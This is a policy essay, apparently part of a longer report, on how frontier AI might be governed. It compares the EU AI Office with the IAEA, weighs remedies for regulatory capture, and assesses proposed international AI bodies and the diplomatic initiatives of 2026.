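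The IAEA has kept both jobs. Its technical cooperation programme, worth about €129 million in 2026, helps members use nuclear technology in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and electricity generation. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined whether this help also spread the means to make weapons. They found that states that had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as work on uranium or reactor fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes.

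The assistance may not have caused the programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for help with uranium. The researchers could adjust for a state's wealth and its enemies, but not for intentions it kept secret. A causal link is still plausible, because engineers who learn to handle uranium for a reactor acquire some of the skills they would need for a weapon, but the finding gives no reason to stop supplying radiotherapy machines.

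Defenders of the dual mandate reply that benefits persuade states to join. Most of the IAEA's 180 members have no nuclear power stations, and a country that gets help with its hospitals has more reason to pay for inspections in other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. But members can receive technical cooperation without joining the treaty, as India and Pakistan have done, so the programme is better at attracting members to the Agency than at getting them to accept full safeguards.

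The AI Office also spends public money on the technology it supervises. Its programmes include GenAI4EU, which supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector, and it helps carry out the EU's strategy for getting companies to adopt AI (European Commission). If the 71 people in the compliance and safety units are about half the staff, the rest mostly do other work, much of it promoting AI.

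The Office's conflict of interest differs from the Atomic Energy Commission's. Most of the grant money goes to European researchers and companies, while most of the leading developers the Office supervises are American. It may therefore be more tempted to favour European developers, especially any it has funded, than to go easy on the whole industry. Even if it treated all developers alike, an American company facing a fine could cite the grants as evidence of bias. The European Commission could move the funding programmes to another department without amending the AI Act. A worldwide body may need to offer benefits to attract countries, but EU members are already bound by the Act, so this defence of a dual mandate hardly applies to the Office.

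### Regulatory capture and its remedies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. It can happen without bribes if officials hope for a job in the industry, rely on companies for information or come to see problems as the companies do. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

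Fairly good evidence supports rules on conflicts of interest. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied about 15,000 votes by members of the FDA's advisory committees. A typical member had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review, but a member with financial ties to that company alone had a 63% chance. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. An AI regulator might therefore worry more about an expert who has worked for one developer than about one who has advised many. It could not easily exclude everybody with industry experience, because the leading companies employ so many specialists.

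Cooling-off periods, which restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving, have less support. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and senior officials generally may not lobby their former colleagues for one year. These rules work only if someone enforces them. In 2020 the EU's Ombudsman found that the European Banking Authority should not have let its executive director leave to run a financial lobby group.

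The evidence is mixed on how much future jobs influence officials. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank supervisors left for the industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks hired them for their expertise, not as a reward for leniency. Neither study shows that a cooling-off period prevents such influence, and a long one would deter the AI specialists whom the AI Office already struggles to recruit. A ban on handling cases that involve a former or prospective employer would deter fewer of them.

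Audits can expose leniency if auditors look at individual cases, as the European Court of Auditors did when it criticised the ECB's treatment of risky banks. According to the EU (2026), the IAEA has an outside auditor, currently India's Comptroller and Auditor General, and an internal oversight office that carries out audits and evaluations. Auditing the accounts helps limit waste, but it cannot show whether an inspector overlooked something.

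When a regulator opens its files, outsiders can check its judgement. The EMA released company reports on the flu drug Tamiflu to researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. In 2014 the researchers concluded that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day in adults and that there was no good evidence it reduced hospital admissions. Governments had already spent heavily on stockpiling it. An AI regulator could not publish everything, since test results might show criminals how to misuse a model.

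Court review has corrected mistakes. In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence, because the EMA had not adequately guarded against conflicts of interest among its experts. But companies sue over decisions that hurt them, and hardly anybody can sue when the AI Office does not impose a fine. The AI Act gives people a right to complain but, unlike data protection law, no right to take the regulator to court if it ignores their complaint.

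The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments for the AI systems it supervises, and the same rule seems to cover decisions to close a case after finding no breach. It does not have to publish a list of the complaints it chose not to investigate, where favouritism would be hardest to see. A yearly list with brief reasons, and with sensitive details removed, would let auditors and members of the European Parliament check those choices.

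## What international AI bodies have been proposed, and would states join?

Proposed international AI bodies range from a panel that writes reports to an inspectorate that could stop a company from deploying a model. The stronger the body, the more a government gives up by joining, and the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, would give up the most.

Ho and colleagues describe four possible bodies, each with existing counterparts.

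| Body | What it would do | Counterparts | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Work out what experts agree on about AI's benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do | The IAEA and the bodies for civil aviation and money laundering | Slow standard-setting, and persuading countries to take part |
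| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | The same models can do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing talent away from their safety teams |

The UN already has something like the first body. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue for governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules. It also has less research to draw on than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used 14,000 papers for one recent assessment.

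Most of the detailed proposals are versions of the governance organisation. They differ mainly in whether it would check companies or governments.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority in a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. The authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. It would focus on threats to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to each country. The essay said little about why a government would admit inspectors.

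Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with a dual mandate like the IAEA's. It would write safety standards and check compliance, and it would give governments a reason to join by helping them share in the benefits of AI. The agency would grow out of the government institutes that already test models. These institutes would first agree on how to test, then turn their methods into common standards, and only later send auditors into data centres. The IAEA's safeguards also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

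The incentive to join would be access to chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This might appeal to China, whose chip imports the United States and its allies already restrict. But the United States would have to promise to sell chips to China, its main rival, if China's safety rules were good enough. An American government that uses export controls to stay ahead of China would find this hard to accept.

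Belfield also answers three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. Some critics say that governments do not agree on the danger, and Belfield replies that testing each new generation of models will supply the evidence. Others object that software is intangible, and Belfield answers that training it takes large and expensive equipment. Others say that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield notes that most people who have assessed it consider it a success.

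Later developments have weakened the reply about equipment the most. It assumes that leading models will keep needing more chips. Belfield conceded that major improvements in algorithms would make the proposals "much less motivating", and developers have since made such improvements.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would leave companies to national regulators and check the regulators' work. It would operate roughly as follows:

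1. Governments agree on minimum standards, such as tests that a developer must run before releasing a model.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the country to see whether its laws and its regulator meet the standards.
4. It certifies countries that pass. It can refuse or withdraw a certificate if a country falls short.
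5. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling them chips.
6. A country may have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

Sanctions are often weakened because each government would like the others to bear the cost. The last step addresses this, since a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own access to the market.

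Certification would also keep foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets, since American officials would inspect American developers. A country with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The import ban would be difficult to apply. If the United States lost its certificate, the Lyon company could no longer sell its recruitment software in Japan, because the software runs on a Californian model. The ban, if read broadly, would also cover a French car whose engineers had used that model to write the braking software, but a customs officer could not detect this by inspecting the car. Certified countries could more easily block access to the models themselves, but their own businesses would then lose tools they depended on.

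The proposal also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer, and exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore avoid the rules by taking over the country's most capable AI project.

### Lessons from airlines and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited its members' supervision of airlines since 1999. It can publish a warning about a country, but other governments decide whether to restrict that country's airlines. In 2015 ICAO warned that Thailand had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The United States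 relies on its own assessment, so it did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Experts from other countries examine a government's laws and how well it enforces them. The FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", and banks and investors become more cautious about dealing with them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

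That pressure is strong, but it seems to change laws more than results. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and procedures, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did too little to apply them. An AI body could have the same difficulty if a government passed a testing law in a few months to keep its certificate, then gave the regulator too few staff to enforce it.

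Powerful countries also get gentler treatment. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for rules on disclosing who really owns a company, but it has never put the country on its grey list. An AI organisation would find it much easier to fail a small country with no leading developer than the United States or China.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even an honest audit of a country can miss a dangerous product. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its work, as they usually did for American aircraft. The FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing employees, and the FAA did not fully understand a new control system that could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

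Other regulators then stopped deferring to the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU did so a day later, both before the United States. The EU's aviation agency did its own review before letting the plane fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

The American system would almost certainly have passed an audit, since the FAA was probably the most respected aviation regulator in the world. The equivalent for AI would be an American regulator that let developers run most of their own tests, while Europe and Japan accepted the results because the United States held a certificate. Importing countries would be safer if they kept the right to test the most capable models themselves and to suspend a single model without waiting for the whole country to fail an audit. Developers would then lose some of the convenience that certification promises, and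 these rights would do little about a model whose weights were already public.

### What governments signed in 2026

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

The clearest call for a new body was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the version published on 21 September. When the Dutch government published it the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

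The signatories wanted developers to accept mandatory tests before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They were more cautious about an international body, and asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds. The text gives this institution no power to punish anyone.

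The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Although Britain did not sign, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

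On 23 September, Security Council representatives heard from AI scientists and executives, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, which is less than the inspectorate he proposed in 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted governments to have ways to evaluate advanced models and verify the models' capabilities.

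France joined a different initiative in November, signing a declaration in Paris with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies would follow safety standards that national authorities had set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The declaration therefore requires less of governments than an international inspectorate would.

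UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados, urging governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

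### The vote of 79 to 57

Two days after the Barbados summit, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the news agency TASS, reported 42 abstentions and listed China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar among the supporters.

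The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and deals with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It would not create a regulator. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU complained that it would influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

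The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for an AI regulator. Norway voted against the draft, although its prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September call. Many governments probably disliked the text or distrusted Russia, its sponsor. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to negotiate a treaty through the UN, since even a non-binding resolution failed to win the support of half the membership.

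### Where the United States and China stand

The United States has opposed a UN role more consistently than any other leading AI power. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. At home, President Trump had several executives sign an agreement in September that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

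But the American government intervenes in AI when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that all users had lost access, and that Europeans had no say in the decision and no way to appeal. The American government seems to object more to sharing control of AI with other governments than to controlling it.

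In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and to keep a few countries and companies from monopolising AI. That appeals to governments that fear being left behind, and it commits China to little, because a body devoted to cooperation does not have to inspect Chinese laboratories.

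### Why Washington and Moscow accepted the IAEA

The United States and the Soviet Union rejected strong international control before they accepted a weak version. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a breach. The Soviet Union refused to freeze its programme while the Americans kept their weapons, and tested a bomb in 1949.

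The IAEA asked much less of the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither had to open its weapons plants, or even its civilian ones, to inspection, and both could expect a permanent place on the Board. The United States wanted some assurance that the reactors it exported would not help other countries make bombs, and the Soviet Union worried especially about West Germany. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the agency unless governments also renounced the use of nuclear weapons, but it dropped this condition after the United States made clear that it would go ahead anyway.

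States that agreed to create the IAEA still disagreed about inspection. The Soviet Union sided with India and others against strong safeguards in the agency's first years, and started to support them only around 1963.

### Is there a similar bargain for AI?

The United States and China share some interests. A terrorist who used an American model to make a pathogen could kill people in China, and a Chinese model that escaped its developers' control could attack American computers. Each government would also benefit from knowing that the other's laboratories had sound safety rules.

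The two leading AI powers may be reluctant to join because, unlike the nuclear powers in the IAEA, they would be the main targets of inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to regular inspections of each other's missile sites only in 1987, thirty years after the IAEA began work. By then each had thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance. In AI, either government may believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and would then have more to fear from undetected cheating.

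Smaller agreements are more realistic. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge was easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand over such decisions, and it included no way to verify compliance. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be similar. Such agreements could build habits of cooperation but would not show whether the two governments would ever accept inspectors.

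Most other countries have no leading AI developer to protect and could gain a good deal from joining. An AI body could give its members computing power and access to models, much as the IAEA gives its members practical help. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that membership of their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative could reward countries for accepting a governance regime.

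Such a promise would have to hold even if a member fell out with the supplier. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that members can buy from if their normal supply fails. An AI body could likewise hold copies of capable models in several countries, so that a decision like the American one in June could not cut everyone off. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a stored model would be out of date within months. Each extra copy would also give thieves another target.

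### A universal treaty

A treaty open to every country is the best way to deal with developers moving abroad to avoid regulation, because it would leave them no unregulated country to move to. It would also give countries without AI companies a vote on the rules, and so a reason to help enforce them.

The objection to a universal treaty is that it would take too long to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, took more than a decade to negotiate and entered into force in 1997. Guterres has asked for a framework within a year. For the United States to join a treaty, two thirds of the Senate would also normally have to approve it, and a text that China, Russia and the United States could all accept might require little beyond what each already does. A universal treaty therefore looks most promising for a narrow ban or a common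 system for reporting incidents.

### A club of willing countries

A small group can move faster, and in AI a few countries have most of the leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A club that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could decide who gets those chips and on what conditions. Small clubs can also grow. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) started with the G7 and a few others, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards.

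Trager and colleagues add that a club can help bring about a wider agreement, because outsiders negotiate more seriously if the club will otherwise go ahead without them. The Soviet Union's change of mind about the IAEA supports this.

Neither of the obvious groups of countries would be suitable. The countries that signed the September call want oversight, but have no authority over most of the leading developers. The members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and chips, have more power over the chip supply, but the alliance's purpose is economic security. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) gives resilient supply chains and the country's leading role in chips as reasons for joining. If the same governments judged whether China's AI laws were safe enough, China would probably see a failed audit as trade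 policy. Ho and colleagues warn that a group of like-minded countries may find it harder to bring others in later.

### Access to the European market

The EU can bind foreign developers without their governments' consent, because anyone who sells a model in Europe must obey the AI Act. Of the three routes, only this one already works in law. EU rules can also influence what companies do outside Europe, because following them everywhere may be cheaper than making a separate European product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". An AI developer that makes its model safer for Europe will often sell the same model elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused.

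The EU can influence a company only while the European market is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Suppose a developer earns 15% of its revenue in the EU. If the rules cost it 3% of its total revenue, it will comply. But if the rules delay each new model worldwide by several months, and it expects to lose 20% of its revenue to faster rivals as a result, it would do better to leave Europe or release its models there later. In 2024, Meta held back some of its models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation.

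Market access also gives the EU little leverage over models that a developer uses only internally, and the American government may retaliate in trade talks if the EU punishes American companies. European rules matter less to China if its developers sell mostly at home.

For the next few years, the European route still seems likely to have the most effect on the leading American developers, because the other routes need the cooperation of the American government, which has so far refused. The EU could also use it to form a group with other countries, by offering to accept safety tests by Britain, Japan or Canada in place of some of its own. The tests would have to meet a common standard, and the AI Office would keep the right to retest any model. This would save developers time and give other governments a share in supervising companies that none of them can supervise well alone.
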